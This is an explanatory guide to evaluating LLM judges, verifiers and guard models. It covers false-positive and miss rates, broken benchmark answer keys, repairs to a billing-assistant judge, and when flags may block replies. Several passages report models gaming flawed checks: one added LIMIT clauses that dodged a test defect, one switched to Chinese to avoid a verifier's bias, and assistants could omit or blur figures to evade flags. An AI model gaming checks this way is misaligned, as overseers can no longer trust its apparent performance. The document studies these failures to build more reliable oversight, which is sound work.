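A generator can also seem to improve because its new outputs happen to avoid a fault in the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that had started adding a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. The clause avoided a defect in the testing software. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the software, much of the apparent improvement disappeared.

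### How false rejections affect training

The best evidence of how generators adapt to a judge's mistakes comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several answers to each question, and a judge, usually called a verifier, accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one test it cites, the verifier AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

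A common training method compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers, two of them correct, and the verifier rejects one of the correct ones. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training discourages the rejected correct answer as strongly as each wrong one. If the verifier rejects both correct answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

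Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that this loss can be large. They examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Two LLMs agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these confirmed all but one. Many of the correct answers used words or notation that the verifier couldn't match to the reference answer. Early in one training run, about 50% of the questions had no correct answer according to the verifier, compared with 35% according to the LLM labels.

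When the researchers added a second check for rejected answers, average scores on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from one benchmark, whose answers are hard to verify, and its average on the other three rose only from 49.5% to 49.7%. The researchers had chosen training questions on which the old verifier made mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

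According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy. When false rejections follow a pattern, a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. One model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer in Chinese. Its accuracy then improved, though later than with an accurate verifier, so accuracy alone wouldn't show that its answers had become useless to someone who reads only English. The researchers also point out that a model learns nothing useful about a subject if the verifier rejects every answer on it.

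Developers who keep rewriting a prompt until the flags stop are applying pressure similar to the training in these studies, although none of the studies trained a customer-service assistant. If the judge never sees the account record, the assistant can avoid flags by leaving out the balance. If the judge flags exact figures, the assistant can write "around $140". If the judge is an NLI model that scores the source's wording higher, the assistant can copy both late-fee passages and leave the customer to add up the $40. The judge in Yang and colleagues' NEIGHBOR study similarly rated the assistant without residents' records above the full version, which the expert preferred.

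### Answer keys that penalised correct behaviour

A faulty reference can also make a good generator look bad. τ-Bench tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop by comparing their actions with a reference solution. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that some of these solutions broke the benchmark's own policies. In one, the agent gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent that followed the policy failed the task, and adjusting it to pass would have taught it to break the policy.

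The researchers corrected the reference solutions and added detail to vague customer instructions. The same agents then scored much higher on the airline tasks:

| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Shop, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 78.9% | 77.1% → 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 72.1% | 73.3% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% → 58.5% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks after the corrections, so a company choosing a model from the original scores would have rejected it. Some of its improvement may come from the clearer instructions, which changed the tasks themselves, and the scores don't separate that effect from the corrected grading.

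Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. One task's instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected Spark SQL, another database language. Most of the agents shown scored higher after the repairs, by up to 12.1%. Other repairs dealt with changed downloads and insufficient computing resources, so this gain doesn't come from grading alone either.

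Anthropic gives another example, in which some tasks from the research organisation METR asked agents to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

Grading faults can be especially common among the tasks that models fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems in this software-repair benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

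To catch such faults early, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and checking that it passes all the graders. This would reveal a grader that rejects everything, but not one that accepts only the reference solution's approach. For the same reason, the billing company needs several correct wordings of each reply among its safe fixtures.

### Loosening the judge until a faulty generator passes

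The opposite mistake is to relax the judge until the flags stop, even though some of them were right. Having found 31 false flags in 40, the billing company might tell its judge to accept any amount of money. It might instead give the judge the account record. Here are invented results for both versions on 200 safe fixtures and 50 known-bad ones, with the flags and misses to expect in a week of 4,000 replies, 100 of which contain violations:

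| Judge | Safe fixtures flagged | Known-bad fixtures caught | Weekly flags | Weekly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 200 | 45 of 50 | 402 | 10 |
| With the account record | 4 of 200 | 45 of 50 | 168 | 10 |
| Told to accept any amount | 2 of 200 | 20 of 50 | 79 | 60 |

The judge that accepts any amount has the fewest flags and the lowest false-positive rate. Its precision is 51% (40 of 79 flags are right), close to the 54% (90 of 168) for the judge with the account record, so staff who read only the flags would see little difference between the two. But the judge that accepts any amount misses six times as many violations, and only the known-bad fixtures reveal this before customers are affected.

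The calibration fixtures described earlier also show which errors the lenient judge misses: a balance stated after a failed lookup (fixture 2), the previous bill given as the current balance (fixture 3) and a wrong fee total (fixture 6).

The company should compare the old and new judges item by item, because their totals can match even when they catch different errors. A new judge might catch five more false promises but miss five more wrong balances. With only 50 known-bad fixtures, a drop from 45 catches to 42 could look like chance, but a person can read the newly missed fixtures in a few minutes and decide whether the judge has stopped checking something important.

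#### What leniency does to a generator

Egashira and colleagues also trained models with a verifier that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so further training did little to make the models more exact, and their accuracy levelled off lower than with an accurate verifier. A billing judge that accepts amounts a few dollars off could similarly hide the difference between a careful assistant and a careless one.

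Excessive leniency may do more damage than excessive strictness. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Rad and colleagues on code generation, in which two verifiers had the same Youden's J (catch rate minus false-positive rate) of 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With accurate rewards, it scored 20.8. The difference between the two kinds of error is small, and the harm each does in a particular product could easily outweigh it.

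Good repairs therefore often make a judge stricter in some respects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. Some of their tests reject correct programs, while others pass incomplete ones. τ-Bench had faults in both directions too. Besides the faulty reference solutions, it counted empty responses as successful, according to CORE-Bench's maintainers. When Sierra, which owns τ-Bench, adopted outside corrections in *𝜏³-Bench*, it fixed wrong expected actions and also tightened the grading criteria.

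#### Keeping the known-bad fixtures useful

Known-bad fixtures can become outdated even if the judge never changes. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier caught 68% of a weaker generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's, and they recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own output at the start and end of training. The billing company should add real mistakes by the new assistant to its known-bad set after every major change, and keep the old fixtures to check that the judge still catches familiar errors.

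The fixtures offer no protection if the company relabels them to suit the assistant. Suppose the assistant keeps giving $30 as the total for two late payments, and someone proposes marking that reply as acceptable because it is only $10 off. The total under the handbook is $40, so the reply should stay labeled as wrong. A label should change only when the rule or the evidence shows that it was wrong. Cuadron and colleagues' correction of the $150 certificate meets that standard because the airline's written policy determines the correct answer.

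## Correcting a judge that over-flags

Judge errors caused 22 of the 40 flags in the billing company's sample. The company can try seven repairs, listed here roughly from least to most effort. Fixture numbers refer to the ten billing fixtures described earlier.

| Repair | Cause of false positives it addresses | How it can add misses | Fixtures to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and label the tool output | The judge lacks the evidence | The judge accepts any figure that appears somewhere in the record | 1, 3 |
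| Write a rule for added details | The rubric treats every addition as invented | The rule excuses unsupported details | 5 to 8 |
| Add a "cannot tell" verdict | The judge has to pass or flag without enough evidence | Real violations end up under "cannot tell" | 1, 2 |
| Require a quotation | The judge raises vague or invented objections | The judge can't quote something that is missing | 2, 9 |
| Check facts with ordinary code first | The judge misreads or distrusts exact values | The code compares the wrong field or an outdated record | 1, 3 |
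| Move the threshold | The judge flags on too little sign of a problem | Subtle violations fall below the line | All |
| Replace or retrain the model | The judge can't tell good text from bad | The new model makes different errors | All |

The company should make one change at a time and rerun the safe and known-bad fixtures after each. If the false-positive rate and the catch rate fall together, the change may only have raised the judge's threshold for flagging.

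### Supply the tool output and label it

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much the source material helps a judge. Their judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it had only a news summary, and 31% when it also had the article. But with the article it caught 84% of the errors, down from 93%. On 1,100 claims from other datasets, providing the source cut the false-positive rate from 43% to 15%.

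Adding other reference material can undo the benefit. When the researchers placed a good human-written summary next to the article, the false-positive rate rose from 31% to 70%. They attribute the rise to the many true details a reference summary leaves out, since the judge flags sentences that mention them. Adding the reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. The billing judge should therefore get the account record and the handbook, but probably not a sample reply.

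A judge also needs the complete record. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the values an agent enters when it calls a tool. In one case, an agent correctly copied a rental car's ID from a list of search results. The ID came 2,946 characters into the list, but the judges' prompt contained only the first 1,000 characters, and all four judges rejected the ID.

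In a controlled test, the researchers moved the right value past the cut and left a wrong one visible. Every judge's AUROC, the chance that the judge scores a random right value above a random wrong one, fell from at least 92% to between 40% and 49%. Guessing would give 50%. The three judges that then received the full history recovered to at least 98%. The restaurant experiment showed that labels on the evidence also matter.

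Searching the history for the value under review and showing the judge the surrounding text can lead it to accept wrong values. Ma and colleagues tried this on 59 wrong values that occurred somewhere in the history, and three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them. In the billing example, a search for "$96.40" would find the previous bill and make fixture 3 look correct.

The researchers' own method, DeRef, avoids this problem by having a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value, then write a note giving the value it expects and where that value comes from. The judge reads this note along with its usual prompt. In the controlled test, DeRef raised AUROC to at least 98% for all four judges. But when the researchers replaced the right value in the note with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 percentage points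 on two of the three benchmarks. A company that adopts DeRef therefore needs to test the note-writing model too.

### Write a rule for details beyond the reference

After their judge marked fee rates that an expert had accepted as fabricated, Yang and colleagues called for explicit rules on evidence beyond the reference answer. If the billing judge does work from reference answers, its prompt could include this rule:

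> A detail is not a violation just because the reference answer omits it. Check it against the account record and the handbook. Flag it if they contradict it or if neither supports it.

Giving the judge a list of requirements can greatly reduce false positives. In an experiment with 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the judge saw the question, the source and a list of requirements. The source accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors. The list removed the most false positives, about 3.6 per error-free answer (a judge can raise several complaints about one answer).

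More instructions can also make a judge stricter. When the same researchers gave a judge a list of 25 types of fault, its catch rate rose by 7.7 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 19. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a judge written guidance on banking conventions and on how to inspect files. The share of items it flagged rose by 2.2 points, its catch rate rose by 2.4, and its precision fell by 3.0.

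Repeating a fact in the prompt may not be enough either. Ma and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct default values, such as a standard setting the user hadn't mentioned, even though the tool's description listed them. Adding a line that restated the default and listed related words in the request changed acceptance by at most about six points, while a note explaining why the default applied raised it to between 73% and 88%. For fixture 5, "add the two fees when the customer asks about two late payments" may therefore work better than another copy of the handbook.

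### Add a "cannot tell" verdict

A judge that can only pass or flag cannot report that its evidence is incomplete. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studies judges that approve an agent's steps before they run. In one setting, a judge rejected 29 faultless sequences of steps, and in 14 cases it cited missing evidence or evidence that didn't support the step. A third verdict for incomplete evidence might have removed up to half of those false positives.

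Judges don't always use the extra verdict when they should, even if the prompt explains it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four LLMs claims with mixed evidence and allowed them to answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". When the prompt only named the options, they chose "supports" or "refutes" for 59% to 64% of these claims. When it also described when to use "conflicting" and gave three examples, they did so for 21% to 48%.

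*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges that had no relevant evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts were right, presumably because the models had learned the answers in training, but a model can't learn a customer's balance that way.

The prompt has to distinguish two similar-looking cases. The judge should return "cannot tell" if the company's software cut off the end of the account record. If the lookup failed and the assistant stated a balance anyway, as in fixture 2, the judge should flag the answer because the missing support is the violation. The software should label the record as complete or incomplete so that the judge can distinguish the two cases.

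The company should count "cannot tell" verdicts separately for safe and known-bad fixtures. Like unreadable replies, these verdicts count as passes if the product sends the message anyway and as flags if it holds the message back.

### Require the judge to quote the conflicting evidence

Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each flag. False positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the catch rate fell by only half a percentage point. They describe this as the gain in precision with the smallest trade-off in their study.

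Jin and Chen recommend something similar for code review, though they didn't test it. The judge would cite the exact part of the requirement that the program breaks and give an input for which the program returns the wrong output. Many of the false objections Jin and Chen collected were too general to meet this standard.

But a strict rule can throw out correct verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used code to check each verdict of a fact-checking model. One rule accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the model had also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of at least 0.6. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and for 33 of them the prompt contained all the evidence needed. Of those 33, the model had chosen that verdict itself in 15, and the code had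 overruled a definite verdict in the other 18. On one dataset of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points.

One of the overruled verdicts was about a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly explained that the evidence refuted the claim, but gave "supported" as its verdict. The code detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. When a judge's explanation and verdict disagree, asking it again might work better than changing the verdict automatically.

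The company could require the billing judge to include a quotation whenever it reports a contradiction, and have code confirm that the quoted words appear in the record or the handbook. That check catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. In fixture 9, the judge could accurately quote the $20 fee from the notice for business accounts and still be wrong to flag a household customer's reply. When the judge reports missing support, it has nothing to quote, so the company should ask it to name the unsupported detail and the documents it searched.

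### Send checkable facts to ordinary code first

The billing company's software can check amounts and dates without an LLM. It can extract them from a reply, work out which database field each should match, and compare the values. If the reply gives a balance of $142.10 and the database has the same figure, the assistant didn't make it up. The software flags any mismatch, and the LLM judge then checks only the remaining claims, such as promises about late fees.

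The code has to compare each figure with the right field, or it will wrongly pass fixture 3, and it can't detect an outdated database record. But it gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute.

The code's result should override the judge's verdict instead of being added to the judge's prompt as evidence. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested both approaches on statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The task was to find formal statements that didn't match their informal versions. Adding the machine-checked evidence to an LLM judge's prompt left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0% compared with 84.5%. Letting the evidence overrule the judge changed seven verdicts and improved five of them. The gain was small because the evidence covered few of the statements.

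### The Fix-guided Verification Filter

Code can also test a judge's objection. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter does this only when the judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. To decide whether the rejection stands, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement and its examples.

The invented examples below use the earlier requirement, "Return the sum of the even numbers in a list".

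| Original program | Judge's version | What the filter does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the repair was unnecessary | The judge rewrites the loop, but both programs return 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the repair broke it | The judge's version rejects negative numbers |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection | The original skips the last number and returns 2 instead of 6 |
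| Fails | Fails | Goes back to the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests | An extra test supplies a word instead of a list |

If two more rounds don't settle the last case, the rejection stands.

Jin and Chen applied the filter to all five of their judges, using the full prompt. These are the averages across the judges:

| Benchmark | False-positive rate, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
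|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter cut the false-positive rate by more than half on every benchmark and raised misses only slightly. But part of that gain reverses harm caused by the full prompt, because asking for an explanation and a fix had made the judges reject more correct programs. With the shortest prompt and no filter, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval programs and accepted 2.4% of buggy ones. With the full prompt and the filter, it rejected 23.2% of correct programs and accepted 1.8% of buggy ones. The other four judges had substantially lower false-positive rates on HumanEval with the full prompt and the filter than with the shortest prompt alone.

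The filter also depends on good tests. A buggy program that passes every test can look equivalent to the judge's correct repair, and the filter will then accept it. Jin and Chen attribute the extra misses on QuixBugs to shallow tests. The miss rate there rose by 2.5 points, or one program in 40, for four of the five judges. GPT-4o's extra tests can also omit an important case or check for something that the requirement doesn't include.

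The result is also difficult to apply elsewhere because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which are the usual standard for deciding whether one of its programs is correct. It therefore had something close to the correct answers. A team with tests that good could settle most cases by running them on the original program, without a judge. The filter matters more where tests are incomplete, but its effect there would probably be smaller.

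The billing company could adapt the idea by asking the judge to write a corrected reply. If the judge flags $142.10 as wrong but its correction also gives $142.10, the software can dismiss that flag. If the correction gives another amount, the software can compare both amounts with the record.

### Move the threshold

Adjusting a judge's threshold helps when the judge has the right evidence but flags on weak signs of a problem. It does little when the evidence is missing. Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values on one benchmark. The judges still accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source text had been cut off from their input than when it was included.

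Each judge needs its own threshold. On the same benchmark, one judge accepted 80% of the correct values at a threshold of 0.631, while another needed a threshold of 0.002 to accept the same share. A judge that returns no score can still be made stricter or more lenient by changing its prompt. Jin and Chen note that the best prompt depends on how serious each kind of error is.

#### Choosing by cost

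Suppose the company tests two thresholds on 1,000 answers, 50 of which are bad. The low threshold flags more. The costs in this invented table take one false positive as the unit:

| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 3 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76 (8%) | 5 (10%) | 91 | 126 |
| High | 19 (2%) | 15 (30%) | 64 | 169 |

The low threshold avoids 10 misses and adds 57 false positives, so it is better only if a miss is more than 5.7 times (57 / 10) as harmful as a false positive. If a false positive takes five minutes of a support worker's time, a miss would have to be as bad as losing about half an hour.

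The break-even point depends on how common violations are:

break-even cost ratio = (difference in false-positive rate / difference in catch rate) × (correct answers / bad answers)

Here the ratio is (0.06 / 0.20) × (950 / 50), or 5.7. If only five of the 1,000 answers were bad, it would be 0.3 × 199, or about 60. A company that improves its assistant should therefore reconsider the threshold, even if the judge hasn't changed.

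#### Choosing by a cap

Many teams can't quantify the harm of a missed violation. They can instead set a limit on the false-positive rate and choose the threshold that catches the most violations within that limit. The upper end of the measured rate's confidence interval should be below the limit, because a threshold can look good by luck.

This makes large sets of safe fixtures valuable. With a cap of 2%, 200 safe fixtures and a one-sided 95% limit, the company could use only a threshold that flagged none of them. With 1,000 safe fixtures, it could allow up to 12 flags.

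*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a similar method to limit the share of a judge's verdicts that are wrong. If the judge is too uncertain about an answer, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers randomly split each set of 2,000 answers in half 100 times, each time choosing the two uncertainty thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. The average error rate stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, generator and dataset.

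The drawback was that the judge often gave no verdict. With a limit of 10%, Qwen3-14B gave verdicts on 78% of one model's answers to one set of trivia questions, but on only 5% of its answers to a harder set. The method also counts both kinds of error together, so a team that wants to cap false positives has to apply the calculation to safe items alone.

The company needs the separate test half here too, because the threshold it picks will tend to suit the fixtures it used to pick it. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that searching many pairs of thresholds weakens the mathematical guarantee, and they report a stricter version that accounts for this.

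### Replace or retrain the model

A new model won't make up for missing evidence, though it is the obvious fix when a judge can't tell good text from bad. Kumar and colleagues compared three models whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The best model without the source had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, while the worst model with the source had 77.5%.

Dücker and colleagues show how a change of model can shift errors from one kind to the other. They built a set of 2,464 criteria for work that AI agents had done on 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers decided independently whether the work met each criterion, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The judge, called Gandalf, is itself an agent that can open the files and run code. The researchers ran it with several models and otherwise kept the setup the same. The rates below follow from the published counts:

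| Model behind the judge | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.8% | 13.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.892 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.3% | 2.7% | 0.849 |

Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol removed about 92 misses per run and added 155 false positives. The difference in F1 was small enough to be chance, so a team looking only at F1 would have missed the change. By the formulas given earlier, d' rose from about 2.6 to 2.9, and c fell from 0.20 to −0.47. The new model was probably somewhat better at telling good work from bad, but it flagged work on much weaker evidence of a problem.

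Switching Archipelago, another judge in the study, from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.4 removed 27 misses but added 238 false positives. A more capable model therefore does not fix over-flagging by itself. After switching models, the company has to measure both error rates again and probably adjust the prompt or threshold.

A model that works well as a judge on one task can also over-flag on another. Kumar and colleagues built a judge that combines a small NLI model's results into a graph of claims and evidence. On answers drawn from supplied documents, it found as many errors as an LLM judge and produced a quarter fewer false positives. On a set of summaries, where the wording differs more from the source, it flagged 92% of the correct summaries.

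Small trials are a poor basis for choosing a judge. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), five models checked 15 correct database queries. Their false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 47%, but with so few queries, none of the differences was statistically significant.

Retraining usually takes the most resources, because it needs many labelled examples that the company can't then use for testing. Lee and colleagues, who tested judges with deliberately false reference answers, suggest but haven't tested training on cases where the judge must follow the reference over its own knowledge to reach the right verdict. This might stop a judge from rejecting a recent date or a new tax rate, but it could also teach the judge to accept whatever an outdated record contains.

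### The billing judge before and after

In this invented example, the company made four of these repairs one after another, using its development fixtures. It then ran each version once on 200 safe and 50 known-bad held-out fixtures. The weekly figures assume 4,000 replies, 100 of which contain a violation.

| Version of the judge | Safe fixtures flagged | Known-bad fixtures missed | False positives per week | Misses per week |
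|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 200 (9%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 351 | 10 |
| With the labelled account record | 6 of 200 (3%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 117 | 10 |
| And a rule for added details | 4 of 200 (2%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 78 | 12 |
| And a required quotation | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 39 | 16 |
| And a code check of amounts and dates | 2 of 200 (1%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 39 | 10 |

The quotation rule made the judge drop some correct flags on wrong balances, and the code check then caught those balances. The false-positive rate clearly fell, since its 95% interval is 6% to 14% for the original judge and 0.3% to 3.6% for the final one. The miss rate is much less certain, because five misses in 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The company needs more known-bad fixtures before it can rule out that the final judge misses more than the original did.

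## Deciding when a flag may block

The billing company's repaired judge wrongly flagged 2 of 200 safe fixtures and caught 45 of 50 known-bad ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what the software does with a flag. A false positive doesn't affect the customer if the software only logs the flag, but if it blocks the reply, a customer who asks what she owes gets no answer.

The fixtures also leave the judge's precision very uncertain. In a week of 4,000 replies, 100 of them with a violation, the company can expect about 90 correct flags. The interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, so there could be anywhere from 12 to 140 false flags, and precision could be anywhere from 88% down to 39%.

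### Five powers, from logging to blocking

The company can increase the judge's power in steps and require more evidence before each one:

| What the software does with a flag | What a false positive costs the customer | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Logs it | Nothing | Verdicts that the software can read |
| Adds a warning to the reply | She doubts a correct balance | An upper bound on the false-positive rate, from safe fixtures |
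| Sends the reply for a second check | She waits | Also the precision on live traffic, which determines how much of the reviewers' time goes to false flags |
| Reroutes the question to another model | She may get a worse answer | Also the catch rate on known-bad fixtures, and a test of the other model's answers |
| Blocks the reply | She gets no answer | All of this for each type of message, plus a way to appeal |

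Suppose the company will accept a false-positive rate of up to 5% for warnings and second checks, 2% for rerouting and 0.5% for blocking. It should set these limits by weighing the harm from a false positive against the harm from a miss, as in the previous section. The upper end of the judge's interval, 3.6%, is low enough for warnings and second checks but too high for rerouting or blocking. To show with fixtures alone that the rate is below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 safe fixtures with no flags.

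The catch rate matters more as the judge gains power, because staff may stop looking for bad replies once they believe the judge blocks them. Different flags can also trigger different actions. For example, the software could block a reply when ordinary code finds that the amount in it differs from the current balance in the database, but only run a second check when the LLM judge flags a promise about late fees.

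The second check can be another model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this arrangement in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, where a small detector screens every request using activity inside the model, and only the requests it flags go through a second check. The detector can then flag more requests, because a false positive usually adds only some extra computing. Anthropic would still have to measure the two checks together.

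A customer can appeal only if they know that the software withheld something. The billing assistant could write, "I couldn't confirm your balance, so a colleague will check it," and a person with the authority to overrule the judge would then review the withheld reply. Successful appeals make good new safe fixtures, but they can't replace a random sample of flags because many customers will give up or phone instead.

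### A trial without power to act

Before the judge can hold anything back, the company can run it on live traffic and send its verdicts only to a log. Customers receive every reply as before. Staff then read random samples of flagged and unflagged replies, mixed together so that the judge's verdict doesn't influence them. Here are invented results from four weeks:

| | Replies | Replies that staff read | Violations they found | Estimated violations in the whole group |
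|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 520 | 200 | 140 | 364 |
| Not flagged | 15,480 | 400 | 1 | 39 |

Precision is 70% (interval 63% to 76%), so about 156 of the 520 flags are false. With roughly 15,600 correct replies, that gives a false-positive rate of 1.0% (interval about 0.8% to 1.2%). This interval is much narrower than the one from the 200 safe fixtures. False positives occur only among flagged replies, so staff can estimate their number well without reading thousands of correct passes.

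Staff also need to check the unflagged sample, because the flagged one contains no misses. Here the estimated catch rate is 364 out of 403, or 90%. But one violation in 400 unflagged replies is consistent with anywhere from 7 to about 217 misses in all the unflagged traffic, so the catch rate could be between 63% and 98%. The company still needs its known-bad fixtures for a better estimate. The unflagged sample is more useful for detecting a very lenient judge and for finding kinds of violation that nobody thought to include in the fixtures.

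The company should also break the results down by type of message. Suppose that 36 of the 60 false flags in the sample were on replies about fees, and that the four weeks included 800 such replies. The judge then wrongly flags about 12% of correct replies about fees and about 0.4% of the rest. Under its limits, the company could only log flags on fee replies for now. For the other replies, the upper end of the interval is 0.6%, so the judge could reroute them but not yet block them.

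#### How long to run it

The trial has to last until there are enough flags to review:

weeks = flags needed / (replies per week × flag rate)

For a sample of 200 flags:

| Replies per week | Flag rate | Flags per week | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 | Just over a day |
| 4,000 | 3% | 120 | Under two weeks |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 10 weeks |
| 400 | 3% | 12 | 17 weeks |

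Even with heavy traffic, the billing company should run the trial for at least a full month, because customers ask different questions before and after their bills are due. A company with only 400 replies a week could review every flag during the trial and accept a wider confidence interval, or it could keep the judge from blocking replies and have a person check whatever it flags.

Reviewing live traffic means storing it, including the tool output that the judge saw, and this can make some users trust the company less. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions as a result, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

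### How guard models treat harmless text

Companies usually give guard models the power to block, so false positives matter more for them than for most judges. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on the reasoning and final answers that four models produced from them. Both ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false-positive rates than miss rates on all three kinds of text. Six other guards, including WildGuard and LlamaGuard-4, had the opposite problem. The most balanced results were these:

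| Guard model | Text | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Reasoning | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final answers | 14.8% | 10.6% |

Even the guard with the best balance on final answers wrongly flagged about one safe answer in seven. Its precision was 83% on a test where 45% of the answers were unsafe. If only 1% of a product's answers were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%.

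Some of these false positives may be label errors, because three LLMs assigned most of the labels by majority vote. Others look like real mistakes. For example, GPTSafeGuard, which generally misses too much, flagged a harmless exchange about investment products because it misclassified a general overview as unqualified financial advice. A guard could wrongly flag a billing assistant's explanation of payment plans in the same way.

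#### The same guard on different test sets

Recent results on XSTest, the set of harmless questions with alarming words and their harmful counterparts, look much better. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents Arbiter, a guard that writes down the strongest harmless and harmful interpretations of a request, then compares them. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe questions and missed 3.0% of the unsafe ones.

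Arbiter takes about ten times as long as a guard that doesn't reason, a serious drawback when a user has to wait for the verdict. The same researchers therefore built a faster successor, LR-Guard, which they describe in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). It does the comparison internally without writing it out. These are the false-positive rates of the two guards, both trained on data from WildGuardMix:

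| Test set | Arbiter | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| ToxicChat | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 38.5% | 40.1% |

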